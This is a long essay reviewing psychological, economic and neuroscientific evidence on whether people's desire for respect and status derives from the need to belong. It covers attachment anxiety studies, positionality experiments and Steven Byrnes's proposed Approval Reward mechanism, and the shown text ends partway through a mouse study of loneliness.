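People seem to know, at least roughly, that being liked and appearing competent take different behavior. Godfrey, Jones and Lord asked some participants to make a conversation partner like them and others to appear competent. The first group smiled, nodded, agreed and complimented their partners, and did not promote themselves. The second group avoided compliments. So self-promotion is probably not just a clumsy attempt to be liked, though people may still underestimate how annoying it is.

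But the researchers told participants what to aim for, so the experiment shows that people use different methods for the two goals, not that they want each for its own sake. Someone might also promote himself so that his colleagues will depend on him. If he does this because he likes them and wants to stay, his self-promotion ultimately serves acceptance.

Reluctance to ask for help is weaker evidence. In Flynn and colleagues' study, business students high in self-monitoring, meaning they adjusted their behaviour to the impression it made, reported a stronger desire for status. They asked fewer classmates for help but gave more, and their classmates held them in higher regard. Ryan and colleagues found that schoolchildren who put social status ahead of other goals more often avoided asking questions in class, even when they didn't understand the lesson.

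Anderson and colleagues argue that these people were putting their acceptance at risk, because asking someone for help can make that person like you more. But this effect is surprising, and most of the students had probably never heard of it. Many people avoid asking for help because they worry that being a nuisance will make others like them less. Giving a lot of help and asking for little also makes sense for someone who is afraid of being unwelcome.

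The third example is that people avoid appearing to conform. People tend to like those who agree with them, so someone who wanted only to be liked should not mind being seen to agree. Yet Braver and colleagues found that people were less willing to yield to a persuasive speech when a third person was watching. Nolan and colleagues found that people in California were reluctant to admit that their neighbours' example had influenced how much energy they saved, although it had influenced them more than anything else in the study.

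In Braver's experiment, yielding would have brought people closer to the speaker's opinion but not necessarily to the observer's, so it's unclear whether resisting made the person they wanted to impress like them any less. The Californians gave up even less, because they behaved like their neighbours while presenting themselves as independent, which could have won them both acceptance and respect. Alternatively, they may not have noticed what influenced them.

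Retaliation more obviously risks harming relationships. Griskevicius and colleagues asked people to imagine that someone at a party had carelessly spilled a drink on them and not apologized. People whose desire for status had first been aroused by the researchers said they would be more likely to retaliate, directly or through means such as gossip. When asked about their most recent act of aggression, 48% of men and 45% of women said the main reason was concern for their status or reputation.

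Someone who retaliates over a spilled drink may want the other guests to respect them. They may instead want the guests to fear them, which is a desire for dominance rather than status. They are not trying to win the affection of the person who spilled the drink, but their final aim could still be acceptance, since people may prefer friends who stand up for themselves.

These behaviours make it unlikely that people want respect only because it makes others like them straight away. But they might still want it because it could make others like them later, since nearly all the people in these examples could expect further contact with somebody who might come to think better of them. Researchers could test this by letting participants choose which of two true stories about themselves to tell a stranger they will never meet again. One story might make a participant look brilliant but cold, and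 the other lovable but rather silly. A participant who chose the first could hardly be hoping for friendship, although she might be acting out of habit.

### Attachment anxiety and status symbols

There is also evidence that the two desires influence each other. Attachment anxiety is a lasting fear of being rejected or abandoned by the people one loves. Psychologists measure it with statements such as "I often worry that my partner does not really love me", and distinguish it from attachment avoidance, which is discomfort with closeness. Agata Gasiorowska, Michał Folwarczny and Tobias Otterbring report six studies of attachment and status, with 4,456 people from five countries, in *Anxious Aspirations* (2026).

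In the pilot study of 386 people in Poland, attachment anxiety had only a weak correlation (0.09, not statistically significant) with agreement with statements such as "I am driven by the pursuit of status". The coefficient rose to 0.19 after controlling for other aspects of attachment, but all the aspects together explained only 2.6% of the variation in striving for status. In a later survey of more than 600 people, attachment anxiety had larger correlations with two measures of striving for status, at 0.32 and 0.29.

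Another survey, of nearly 1,000 people in Britain and South Africa, distinguished between pursuing high rank through dominance and pursuing it through prestige, or freely given respect. Attachment anxiety correlated at 0.33 with pursuing dominance and −0.12 with pursuing prestige. Anxious people did not seek freely given respect more than others did, and may have sought it slightly less, so the study is poor evidence that the desire for respect comes from insecurity about being loved.

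The researchers think anxious people pursue status because they feel more threatened by rivals of their own sex. Earlier, *Anxious and status signaling* (Gasiorowska, Folwarczny and Otterbring, 2022) examined materialism as the link between attachment and buying status goods. The summary of the newer research gives rivalry the larger role, but in a survey about buying such goods, the indirect effect through materialism was more than twice as large as the one through rivalry (0.19 against 0.08 for people who answered about romantic relationships). In a university press release, *The fear of being abandoned can drive us* (Christiansen, 2026), Otterbring says more cautiously that rivalry is "just as important as owning nice things".

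Two experiments tested whether attachment anxiety causes people to want status symbols. In the first, about 380 people recalled either a relationship in which they had wanted more closeness than the other person did, or one in which they had felt uncomfortable with closeness. They then rated how much they wanted various cars. According to Hedrih (2026), in *New psychology study links relationship insecurity to the pursuit of wealth*, the people who had recalled wanting more closeness wanted high-status cars more.

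In the second experiment, about 1,360 participants rated houses. The comparison group recalled a bad experience with a stranger, so that any difference would not be due simply to thinking about something unpleasant. Everyone also imagined meeting an attractive person after a long time alone. Some read that three other people wanted a date with that person, some read that there was no competition, and the rest read nothing about rivals.

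Overall, recalling the anxious relationship had no detectable effect on how much people wanted the houses. It slightly raised their desire for high-status houses relative to medium-status ones (coefficient 0.06). The coefficients in the supplement to *Anxious Aspirations* show that this effect was weaker among people who imagined three rivals, or none, than among people who read nothing about rivals. Hedrih writes the opposite, that boosting rivalry made the effect stronger. Perhaps anxious people assume that they have rivals, so telling everyone about rivals removes the difference between them and the comparison group. Among people who read nothing about rivals, those who had recalled the anxious relationship did feel more competitive than the comparison group.

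These participants may have wanted status symbols as a means to acceptance, since an expensive house may help its owner attract a partner. They may also have wanted them for comfort or financial security, though that would not obviously explain why only high-status houses became more attractive. Wanting cars and houses is also a rough measure of wanting respect.

Otterbring instead interprets status as compensating anxious people for the secure relationships they lack. This differs from using status to get love, as a man does when he buys a sports car to win back his wife. A man who buys one because he has given up on her is looking for consolation. If it does console him, status must either be rewarding in itself or satisfy some broader need that love also satisfies, such as the need to feel valued. In either case, the desire for status would not derive from the need to belong.

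### Whether security reduces the desire for status

Relationship insecurity could increase the desire for status even if that desire were separate from the need to belong. Similarly, tired people tend to eat more, but hunger doesn't derive from the need for sleep. If the desire for status derives entirely from the need to belong, people who feel securely accepted should have much less of it.

Among people who feel equally respected, those who feel less accepted want status slightly more. In Mahadevan and colleagues' survey, the overall correlation between feeling accepted and wanting status was 0.01. But people who feel accepted also tend to feel respected, and people who feel respected want status slightly more, which could hide an effect of acceptance. Using the published correlations to control for feeling respected gives a correlation of about −0.12 between feeling accepted and wanting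 status.

The same calculation in the other direction gives a correlation of only −0.04 between feeling respected and wanting acceptance. One would expect some such asymmetry if people want status partly to gain acceptance but not the reverse. However, the two figures are close, and both come from one survey.

If people wanted status only as a way to be accepted, we would expect a much stronger negative correlation than −0.12 between feeling accepted and wanting status. But the survey may not be a fair test, because feeling accepted barely correlated even with the desire for acceptance itself (−0.08). People who badly want to be accepted may work harder at it and succeed, which would hide any tendency for the desire to fade once satisfied. An experiment that made people feel more secure in their relationships would avoid this problem, as long as it measured how much they wanted other people's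 respect rather than a bigger house.

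## Whether wanting respect means wanting to rank above others

The desire for respect is ambiguous. A woman may want her colleagues to think highly of her, or to think more highly of her than of each other. A group can respect all its members, but it can't respect them all more than average. Ranking above one's friends also seems a poor way to keep them, so the need to belong would explain a wish for respect more easily than a wish for superiority.

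Ridgeway and Markus (2022), in *The Significance of Status*, call status "a form of inequality based on esteem, respect, and honor", so wanting high status, as they define it, means wanting to rank above somebody. Anderson and colleagues describe status as vertical and belonging as horizontal, but their definition leaves open whether people mind how much respect others get.

### Three wishes

Three different wishes can be written as simple functions:

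- **To be accepted enough:** min(a, a*), where a is the acceptance a person has and a* is the amount that is enough. The function takes the smaller of the two, so acceptance beyond a* adds nothing.
- **To be respected:** r, the respect a person receives. More is always better, whatever others receive.
- **To be respected more than others:** r − m, where m is the average respect in the group.

Suppose the four members of a quiz team have respect scores of 8, 6, 6 and 4, so the average is 6. They win a few matches, and everyone's score rises by 2.

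| Member | r before | r − m before | r after | r − m after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 8 | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| Bola | 6 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Carl | 6 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Dina | 4 | −2 | 6 | −2 |
| Total | 24 | 0 | 32 | 0 |

Suppose every member of a group gains the same amount of respect. They are all better off if they want respect itself, but not if each wants more respect than the others, because their relative positions haven't changed. Differences from the group's average always sum to zero, so one member can improve her position relative to that average only if someone else's gets worse.

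*Cardinal Sins?*, an economic analysis of conspicuous spending, distinguishes rivalrous preferences from a milder kind of comparison, inequity aversion, in which doing worse than others matters more than doing better. In an extreme version, a person would mind being below average but gain nothing from being above it, which gives min(r − m, 0). Dina would then have −2 and the other three would have 0. Equal respect would fully satisfy all four, whereas they could not all be satisfied if each wanted to be above average. A wish not to be looked down on can therefore resemble a wish for superiority, but it is much easier for a group to satisfy.

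### Ratings in groups of five

Anderson and Hildreth (2016), in *Striving for superiority*, tested whether people want respect itself or more respect than others have. Their laboratory experiment appears to be the one described earlier, in which 226 students learned that their teammates had rated their status at 4 or 6 out of 7, and that the teammates themselves were typically rated 4 or 6.

| Own rating | Teammates' rating | Difference | Prospect of leading the group |
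|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 2 | Very good |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | About one in five |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | About one in five |
| 4 | 6 | −2 | Very poor |

Students with a 6 felt better when their teammates had 4s than when everyone had a 6, although the difference just missed statistical significance (p = 0.051). Students in groups where everyone had a 6 felt no better than students in groups where everyone had a 4. This is what r − m predicts. If the students had wanted respect regardless of what others got, those in the groups full of 6s should have felt better.

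The teammates' ratings had no effect on how much status students thought they themselves had, so students don't seem to have discounted a 6 from people who give everyone a 6. The pattern also didn't depend consistently on sex, age or narcissism.

However, the comparison between the two equal groups involved only about 113 students and could easily have missed a difference of a third of a standard deviation. The news about students' own ratings also changed their estimates less than the news about their teammates' ratings. A 6 instead of a 4 raised students' estimates of their own status by 0.77 points and their estimates of their teammates' status by 1.00.

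A more serious problem is that the prospect of leading the group could explain the results by itself. The last column of the table puts the four conditions in the same order as the differences in rating. A student who cared only about leading would have felt best when rated 6 in a group of 4s, worst when rated 4 in a group of 6s, and about the same in the two groups with equal ratings.

The experiment also provides weak evidence that falling behind matters more than getting ahead. If the four conditions had equal numbers of students, the published statistics imply that the teammates' ratings affected students with a 4 about 1.6 times as much as students with a 6. But a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

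### Choices between imagined groups

Anderson and Hildreth also asked 715 people, recruited online, to choose between two imaginary groups. In group A, the participant's status would be 5 on a scale from 1 to 7, and the others' would average 6. In group B, the others' status would average 4, and the participant's would be between 3.33 and 5, depending on which version of the group the participant saw.

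| Own status in group B | Preferred B | Expected to be happier in B |
|---|---|---|
| 5.00 | 75% | 75% |
| 4.75 | 66% | 70% |
| 4.50 | 64% | 62% |
| 4.08 | 53% | 59% |
| 3.67 | 44% | 50% |
| 3.50 | 31% | 37% |
| 3.33 | 27% | 29% |

To summarize these answers, they used a measure from economics, the degree of positionality (γ). It assumes that people value r ÷ m^γ, where m is now the average respect that the others get. Someone with a γ of 0 cares only about how much respect she gets herself, while someone with a γ of 1 cares only about the ratio of her respect to other people's. Someone with a γ of 0.5 would be equally happy to join group A or the version of group B in the fourth row, because 5 ÷ √6 and 4.08 ÷ √4 are both about 2.04.

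The average γ was 0.52 for the group people preferred and 0.56 for the group they expected to be happier in, so people gave about equal weight to how much respect they would get and how it compared with what others got. In the laboratory, only the comparison had seemed to matter. Anderson and Hildreth suggest that people in the survey played down their competitiveness to make a better impression. This is plausible, since *Be careful what you wish for* found that people who seem to want status strike others as less caring. However, a participant in an online survey has few people to impress. The prospect of leading may instead have made the students in the laboratory more competitive than usual.

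None of the choices offered equal status. Group A always put the participant below the others, so someone who chose group B may have wanted to rank above people or just to avoid ranking below them. In the last three rows, the participant would be below the others in both groups. At 3.67, 44% still preferred group B, where they would trail by a third of a point instead of a whole point, so they cannot have been choosing to rank above the others.

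The instructions also defined high status partly as having one's suggestions followed, and low status as having them ignored. Influence is relative in a way that admiration need not be. Five friends can all admire each other, but they can't all get their way if they disagree about where to eat. Someone who cared only about having a say could reasonably give up some status to avoid being the least influential person in the group.

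### Positional goods

Economists call a good positional if people care about having more of it than others. In a survey published in 1998, Sara Solnick and David Hemenway asked people to choose between two worlds. According to Harvard Magazine, people would have more of a good than everyone else in the first world, and twice as much of it as in the first but less than everyone else in the second. When the good was income, 48% rejected the second world.

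Alpizar, Carlsson and Johansson-Stenman note in *How Much Do We Care About Absolute Versus Relative Income and Consumption* that people cared most about their relative position in attractiveness and praise from a supervisor, and least in vacation time. A 2005 follow-up, quoted in the blog post *Mea Culpa*, found that health and safety were among the least positional goods and that age, gender and income made no significant difference.

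Praise from a supervisor is the closest of these goods to respect, so the result seems to support r − m. But praise also influences who gets promoted. An employee who wanted a promotion and didn't care about respect would still rather have a little praise while her colleagues got none than a lot while they got more. Good looks likewise help people compete for partners, whereas a longer holiday is just as restful if everyone else gets one too.

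People may not want to be far ahead, either. The University of Vermont sums up Solnick's later research with the phrase "just ahead of the Joneses". Wanting to be just ahead is closer to wanting to avoid being behind, with a small margin for safety, than to wanting the largest possible lead.

*Is relative income of overriding importance for individuals?* rejects such surveys as evidence about income, arguing that the answers depend on how the survey is set up and how much respondents know, and that people's actual choices show an interest in real income. Most people have never had to choose between two societies, so they probably aren't good at predicting which they would prefer.

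The economist Robert Frank found a sign in real pay that people care how they rank against others. As Anderson and colleagues report, firms pay their most productive workers less than they contribute and their least productive workers more. Frank suggests that the best workers accept lower pay to stay near the top of their firm, a position they might lose at a better one. But employers may also keep pay fairly equal to avoid resentment, or because they don't know exactly who contributes what. In a more direct test, Yap, Galinsky and Anderson asked people whether they would rather work for a middling organization where their profession had high status or a prestigious one where it had only moderate status. The great majority chose the middling one.

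*Competitive Preferences and Status as an Incentive* describes an experiment in which participants got the same pay however well they did. They still worked harder when they knew how their performance compared with other people's, and some paid to sabotage others' output. Sabotage doesn't improve the saboteur's own output, so these people evidently cared about their relative position. But wanting a higher rank isn't the same as wanting respect, since few people admire a saboteur.

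### Preferred rank in real groups

In a laboratory study, 88% of people wanted the first or second rank in their group. They may have wanted to be above others, or they may have wanted only respect, since the highest-ranking members of a group usually also get the most respect. In the quiz team, Ana has the highest r and the highest r − m, so anyone with either wish would want her place.

Only 55% of participants wanted to be at or near the top of their own groups. Anderson and Hildreth listed this research among earlier work suggesting that people don't care about outranking others, but set it aside because participants had named the rank they felt obliged to take. The research is weak evidence for either view. The gap between the two figures may partly reflect that outranking strangers in a laboratory has no downside, whereas outranking friends may cause awkwardness.

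Some people seem to avoid promotion. *The Full Spectrum of Status Striving Motivation*, a UCLA doctoral dissertation, calls them "stasis-strivers". They work hard at their present job but avoid opportunities for higher status, though they may still want respect for doing the job well. A forum post, *Status—is it what we think it is?*, gives a reason for preferring a low position: people who take control face challenges from others and may be blamed for bad decisions. If some people prefer a low position, a group can be content with its hierarchy even though relative respect is zero-sum.

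People also belong to several groups. The worst player in a quiz team may be the best singer in her choir and care much more about singing. Differences from the average level of respect sum to zero within each group, but everyone could still be above average in the group that matters most to them.

There is fairly good evidence that people care how much respect they get compared with others. The evidence is much weaker on whether they want to rank above others or only to avoid ranking below them, because just one of these studies offered equality as an alternative, and its participants were promised that a leader would be chosen.

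### Whether status satiates

People with enough close relationships seem to lose interest in forming new ones, as min(a, a*) implies. If people want as much respect as possible, no amount should satisfy them. Some researchers go further and argue that having status makes people want it more.

Blader and Chen's negotiators, for example, cared more about being respected after hearing that they already were. In a 2009 experiment by Robb Willer, participants played a game in which they could contribute to a group fund. Willer then told some, chosen at random, that the other members thought them highly prestigious and honourable, and told the rest that the others thought them only moderately so. In the next round, the first group gave more than before and the second gave less. Anderson, Hildreth and Sharps (2020) reached the same conclusion in *The Possession of High Status Strengthens the Status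 Motive*.

Willer argues that contributing earns people status because it shows concern for the group, so the honoured participants in this research may have given more to the group to earn more status. They may also have given more because they felt they belonged, since participants who heard that their group respected them identified with it more and thought it more cohesive. Or they may have wanted to repay a kindness.

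Pettit and colleagues' finding that people will pay more to avoid losing status than to gain it is even less clear evidence on this question. Suppose people want respect only up to some sufficient amount r*, so that the function is min(r, r*). Someone who has just reached r* gains nothing from more respect but loses from less, so she should pay to keep what she has and nothing for an increase. We would therefore expect this finding if people can have enough status, although ordinary dislike of losses could also explain it.

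Other evidence that high-status people are sensitive about their status also doesn't show that they want to climb higher. Marr and Thau found that baseball players performed worse after losing a salary arbitration hearing, and that the decline was greatest among players with the most awards and All-Star selections. *Economic Inequality Increases the Preference for Status Consumption* points out that people at the top of a hierarchy can be anxious about status because they fear falling. Similarly, someone with six close friends may not want a seventh but would still be upset if one of the six stopped calling.

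It would be fairer to ask whether people who already have plenty of respect still seek it from new people, as researchers have asked about friendship. Blader and Chen came close, because their negotiators wanted respect from someone new. But they were playing a role, and may have thought that a famous person would expect deference.

Comparison with others could also make the desire for status look insatiable when it isn't. If Ana moves to a stronger team whose members average 9, her score of 8 puts her about a point below average instead of 2 above. She may start working for more respect, and an observer might conclude that success had made her want more of it, when she only wants to keep up. Rich people have richer neighbours, which may be why they keep comparing themselves with others. Lubag (2024), in *Economic inequality fuels desire for wealth and status, reveals global study*, reports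 that greater inequality increased the desire for wealth and status across social classes, and that among the better-off this was due to social comparison.

### Equal respect and scarce acceptance

Anderson and Hildreth describe an imaginary team of scientists who defer to the best theorist when forming hypotheses, the best statistician when analysing data and the best writer when reporting the results. The scientists have equal status overall. Anderson and Hildreth think such groups are extremely rare and that people's desire for superiority may be one reason.

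There are other possible reasons. Groups need someone to make decisions, and some people are better at the work. People also tend to admire whoever does something best, so a person may have to outperform others to be admired. A violinist who practises to become the best in her orchestra may want only to be admired, and be happy for the audience to admire the cellists just as much. She would then be competing because of how people give out respect, not because she wants more of it than others.

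Colleagues of equal rank often defer to each other. In UNC Kenan-Flagler's *The Deference Between Us*, the organizational researcher Alison Fragale explains this as a way to signal that they accept the relationship and do not intend to challenge it. Such deference has more to do with avoiding conflict than with admiration, so it is only modest evidence that people can be satisfied with equal respect.

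The UCLA dissertation offers better evidence that people care about respect as well as rank. It distinguishes conflicts over rank, in which one person's gain is another's loss, from conflicts over respect, in which both people can get what they want. It reports that people who challenge someone's status provoke less hostility if they also affirm their respect for that person. If people cared only about rank, hearing that a challenger respects them should not make them much less hostile.

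Acceptance isn't always available to everyone. A person can have many friends but only one best friend, and a quiz team of four has no room for a fifth, so someone who wants only acceptance may have to outrank a rival. Acceptance by a prestigious group can be especially precarious. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Group Identity Emphasized More by Those Who Just Make the Cut*, marginal members of such groups emphasize their membership more than secure members do. They may fear losing their place or want to share in the group's prestige.

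Competing for a place on a team is therefore poor evidence that someone wants to rank above others. Her behavior after she gets the place is better evidence. If she wanted only to belong, she should stop minding who is better than her once her place is secure, even if she is the weakest member.

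## Whether one brain mechanism could produce both motives

A team member's behaviour once her place on the team is secure may show what she wants, but not what in her brain makes her want it. She could want affection and respect each for its own sake even if a single brain mechanism produces both desires. Steven Byrnes, a researcher at the Astera Institute who studies the brain for ideas about AI safety, has proposed such a mechanism. If he is right, the desire for status doesn't come from the need to belong, but the two aren't independent either.

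### Innate drives and learned goals

An innate drive makes something rewarding because of how genes build the brain. Babies don't have to learn that pain is bad or that eating when hungry is good. A learned goal becomes attractive through experience. For example, children start to want banknotes once they find out what banknotes can buy.

A learned goal need not be derivative, since a miser has learned to want money but now wants it for its own sake.

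In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes argues that the desire to be liked or admired is innate. Children crave admiration from a very young age, even when it brings them nothing else. Adults may be happier to hear that a film star secretly thinks well of them than that an obscure official does, even if the official could do more for them. The desire seems to exist in every culture but varies a lot from person to person, as sensitivity to pain does. Byrnes expects less variation in useful habits that people learn, such as scratching an itch with their fingernails, which almost everyone does.

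None of this rules out learning. By the time a toddler starts showing off, her parents' smiles have come with food and cuddles for a year or more, so she could have learned to like the smiles. Learned tastes, such as a love of chess, also vary a great deal.

### A reward for other people's feelings

Byrnes divides the brain into two subsystems. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, starts out more or less random and builds a model of the world from experience. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, consists of circuits that genes specify in some detail, and it produces the rewards that shape what a person learns to pursue. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* compares the learning subsystem to an artificial neural network, which can learn almost anything, depending on what it is rewarded for in training.

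This division creates what Byrnes calls the symbol grounding problem. Suppose a woman gathers from a colleague's remark about politics that he thinks she is stupid. Her brain represents the colleague, the remark and the insult as patterns of activity that formed during her lifetime. Her genes could not have specified which patterns would stand for this insult, yet the insult hurts immediately. Something must connect the learned patterns to the inborn reaction.

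Byrnes proposes a solution in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, which he first published in 2024. Imagine that a head chef tastes a trainee's soup, looks up at him and smiles. The proposed process has five steps:

1. Inborn detectors in the trainee's brainstem respond to simple signs of another person, such as a face or a voice. They switch on a signal that he is thinking about someone.
2. Learning extends this signal to situations in which nobody is in view. People can feel jumpy when they hear that there is a spider behind them, and in the same way the trainee's signal can come on when he merely thinks about the chef.
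3. While the signal is on, his brain briefly stops attending to the state of his own body. Any concept of a feeling that is active at that moment is therefore probably about the chef. Here the concept is pleasure.
4. A part of his brain that has learned to recognize his own pleasure now responds to hers. It does not learn anything from such moments, so it doesn't come to confuse her feelings with his. Its output gives the steering subsystem a usable sign that the chef is pleased, even though that subsystem has no concept of soup.
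5. The steering subsystem produces a reward.

All this takes a fraction of a second and requires much less than empathy in the usual sense, because the trainee does not have to imagine being the chef.

The reward also depends on whether his brain treats the chef as a friend or an enemy, and on how physically aroused he is, which reflects how much seems to be at stake. In simplified form:

reward = a × f × p

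Here a is his arousal, f is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy, and p is how pleased the other person seems to be (negative if she seems displeased). When an enemy seems miserable, f and p are both negative, so the reward is positive, which would explain spite. A frown from the chef hurts more than one from a friendly neighbour because a is larger.

Byrnes thinks the same circuit also explains why the trainee wants the chef to be happy with him, and not just happy in general. The detectors respond especially strongly to eye contact, and someone who makes eye contact with you is usually thinking about you. The chef's feelings therefore affect the trainee most when they are about him, so he learns to want her to feel good about him in particular.

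Byrnes calls this effect Approval Reward and the more general reward for other people's happiness Sympathy Reward. According to *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien*, Approval Reward is strongest when two people are interacting and paying attention to each other.

### Several motives from one reward

Byrnes derives at least three familiar motives from Approval Reward. The first is a desire for credit and a dislike of blame. The trainee wants to save a sauce from burning because the chef will be pleased with him. He also wants her to know that he saved it, and if he burned it himself, he may pretend not to have noticed.

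Another desire is to be liked and admired. The chef may be glad to see the trainee on a morning when he hasn't done anything for her yet. Her pleasure is still rewarding to him because it is about him. Byrnes identifies this desire with seeking prestige.

The third is a desire to follow norms. People want to do what their friends and idols would approve of, which may mean being honest, being ruthless or wearing baggy jeans. Byrnes points out that 13-year-olds copy 17-year-olds and ignore 40-year-olds. This makes sense if 13-year-olds care more about the approval of 17-year-olds, but a general instinct to conform would not explain it.

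Approval Reward explains less well why people punish others for breaking norms. One reader pointed out to Byrnes that punishing dishonesty wins approval only if people already see punishment as a sign of valuing honesty. Byrnes replied that people first get angry for other reasons, for example because they want pizza and their sister is pushing for sushi. Everyone then learns that anger shows what a person cares about, and people begin to show anger to win approval. He admits that he hasn't worked out the first step in detail.

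People can also get a weaker version of the reward by imagining someone's approval. Byrnes thinks pride consists of this, and guesses that some people may do it 10,000 times a day, often without noticing. This could explain why people sometimes stand by a principle when everyone around them will despise them for it. They may be imagining the approval of a dead grandmother or a character in a novel.

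Some writers explain all this behaviour as a pursuit of prestige. They think someone enjoys giving a friend good news because the friend will think more highly of her afterwards. Byrnes thinks she enjoys it because the friend is happy with her at that moment, and any prestige is a side effect. He concedes that the two theories predict nearly the same behaviour, so it is hard to tell from ordinary observation which is right.

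### Why Byrnes gave up a dedicated drive

Byrnes used to believe that people have a dedicated "drive to feel liked / admired" with its own brain circuit. He gave it up when he concluded that the circuit he had proposed for compassion and spite would produce the same desire on its own.

Byrnes also changed his mind about whose admiration people want. He used to think that people want to be admired by those they admire, but now thinks it depends on how much seems to be at stake with that person. An employee may care a lot about the approval of a boss she only mildly likes. Byrnes's nine-year-old son badly wanted to impress his parents, but hardly cared that a four-year-old visitor idolized him.

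Simplicity is a fairly weak reason to prefer one circuit to two. Byrnes writes that the behaviour he explains with one circuit could equally well have involved "two or three or seven different circuits".

In Byrnes's everyday experience, compassionate people aren't the ones who care most about being admired, which might also seem hard to explain if one circuit produces both motives. He suggests that the circuit may be active in different situations in different people. Someone who barely reacts to a voice across the room, but does react when people look her in the eye, will mostly learn to want approval. Someone who notices every distant voice but finds eye contact overwhelming will mostly learn compassion. Byrnes suggests that many autistic people are like this. His explanation is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because one circuit can now produce almost any mixture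 of the two motives.

Byrnes also treats liking and admiring as much the same thing. A reader of his earlier essay *Valence and social status* objected that people can like someone very much without granting them high status. Research supports the reader. Los Angeles pupils distinguished between liking and respect in their answers, and students who heard that they would be respected in life did not expect to be better liked.

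However, people can distinguish affection from admiration even if the reward does not. Sugar makes both grapes and toffee rewarding, but a child can still tell them apart and may much prefer toffee. Similarly, a boy whose father beams at his jokes and a boy whose father beams at his good marks may grow up wanting different kinds of regard. Grandiose narcissists are harder to explain. If they want status so much because their Approval Reward is unusually strong, it isn't obvious why they should want affection less than other people do.

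### Whether genes could make people want status itself

Byrnes accepts that people want status, but argues that status itself can't be an innate goal. Each brain has to learn what status is, and the signs of it range from cattle to journal citations. To make people want it directly, genes would have to connect a reward to a concept that each brain has yet to form and will form differently. Genes can connect rewards to faces, voices and a person's own feelings, because the steering subsystem can detect those. Such rewards may lead most people to want status, but they won't match it exactly and will also lead to other desires.

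He makes a related argument about self-deception with an example from programming. Suppose someone writes code that trains an image classifier on whatever pictures users supply. No edit to that code could make the finished classifier confused specifically about the shape of a Toyota Camry's tyres.

Eli Tyre takes almost the opposite view in *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status*. Tyre points out that people spend decades on careers their distant ancestors could not have imagined, to gain prestige by local standards. Tyre contrasts this with sexual attraction, since many heterosexual men are attracted to physical features that used to indicate fertility, and stay attracted to a particular woman after learning that she is infertile. There seems to be no comparable list of sights and sounds for status, which people seek even on internet forums where they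 never see each other's faces. Tyre concludes that evolution can make people pursue an abstract concept, at least in some cases.

Byrnes replied that the reward starts with people meeting in person and then spreads to similar situations, including online ones. It can spread because the concept of being happy applies both to oneself and to others, which lets the brain link a person's own feelings to other people's. Genes could not use this mechanism to make people want just any abstract thing, such as having as many descendants as possible.

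Tyre's examples are good evidence that adults pursue something abstract, but not that genes specified it. People also pursue abstract things that nobody thinks are innate goals, such as a high credit rating. In a footnote, Tyre raised another problem, which several readers took up. If "status" is just our name for whatever people seek, it is no surprise that they seek it. One reader learned that being groomed is a mark of status in some primates, but did not start looking for opportunities to be groomed.

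Evolutionary psychologists often propose specialized mechanisms for status, as they do for different kinds of relationship. Cheng (2010) hypothesizes that authentic pride helps people gain prestige through skill, while hubristic pride, the arrogant kind, helps them gain dominance through intimidation. Henrich and Gil-White had already distinguished these two ways of gaining status.

Byrnes rejects much of this approach because he thinks the cortex has to learn its concepts from scratch. But he acknowledges that someone could argue the reverse, that if learning from scratch makes social instincts so hard to explain, perhaps the cortex doesn't learn that way. His case against an innate desire for status therefore depends on his general theory of the brain. A biologist who thinks genes give the cortex some ready-made social concepts has no reason to accept his case.

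The two sides may also disagree less than they seem to. An evolutionary psychologist can say that people want approval because it helped their ancestors gain status, without saying how the brain produces that desire. Approval Reward could be the mechanism that produces it.

### The drive to be feared

Byrnes proposes a separate innate drive for dominance, which he calls the "drive to feel feared". Its circuit would work like the one for approval, except it would produce a reward when another person seemed to feel fear or submit. Natural selection could easily have favoured it, since an animal whose rivals back down gets food and mates without the risk of a fight.

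The circuit needs at least one refinement, because as first described it could reward a boy for seeing his friend give in to a bully who was threatening them both. Byrnes suggests that the circuit might switch off when a person is himself afraid.

In *Social status part 2/2*, Byrnes writes that he doesn't think people have an innate drive to lead. Some people want to be admired and others want to be feared, and either desire can make a person try to take charge.

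There is good evidence that dominance and prestige are different, some of which Zeng, Cheng and Henrich review in *Dominance in Humans*. A summary in *Current Directions in Psychological Science* reports that people who pursue dominance differ from people who pursue prestige in personality, emotions, leadership and physiology. In the survey from Britain and South Africa, attachment anxiety was associated with pursuing dominance but not prestige.

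These differences don't require two innate rewards. A big, clumsy boy may learn that threats work better for him than skill, while his small, clever sister learns the reverse. Some researchers also doubt that admiration matters much to status. *Psychological Foundations of Human Status Allocation* (2020) describes conflict-based theories, in which people give way to whoever could win a fight, whether or not they see any value in that person.

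### Loneliness in mice

Byrnes thinks that loneliness comes from a different circuit than the one for approval. His theory therefore divides social motives differently from the usual division into acceptance and status.

| Proposed drive | What satisfies it | Motives it helps to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | Company | Part of the need to belong |
| Approval Reward | Others feeling good about oneself | Another part of the need to belong, and the desire for status |
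| Drive to be feared | Others showing fear or submission | The desire for dominance |

The need to belong would then combine different drives. A widower who misses having someone in the house and a new pupil who wants her classmates to like her would be responding to different ones, and the pupil would have more in common with someone who wants to be admired than with the widower. Byrnes lists love as a separate drive with its own circuit, so the wish for a lasting bond may have another source.

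The best evidence for a separate loneliness circuit comes from mice. In *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis* (2025), Liu, Rahman and colleagues separated adult sisters that had shared a cage, kept them alone for up to five days, and then reunited them for ten minutes. They used females because isolated males tend to fight or mate. In all six strains they tested, the mice spent more time interacting after isolation than before, though some strains reacted much more strongly than others.

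The effect of isolation looked a lot like hunger. Longer isolation made the mice more sociable when they were reunited, but the effect levelled off after about five days. An hour together was enough to satisfy the need built up over five days alone. Isolation did not make the mice more interested in objects or more anxious, so they seem to have wanted company in particular. They also became less interested in unfamiliar mice, which suggests they wanted their old companions back.

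The researchers then recorded from a small part of the hypothalamus, the medial preoptic nucleus. Some neurons there were active when a mouse was alone and went quiet when a companion arrived. Others did the opposite. Neither hunger nor physical restraint activated either group.

To find out what the neurons do, the researchers used light to switch them on or off:

- Switching on the "isolation" neurons made mice seek contact even though they had been living with others. Mice avoided the place where this happened, so it was probably unpleasant.
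- Switching off the same neurons in isolated mice made them less sociable at the reunion.
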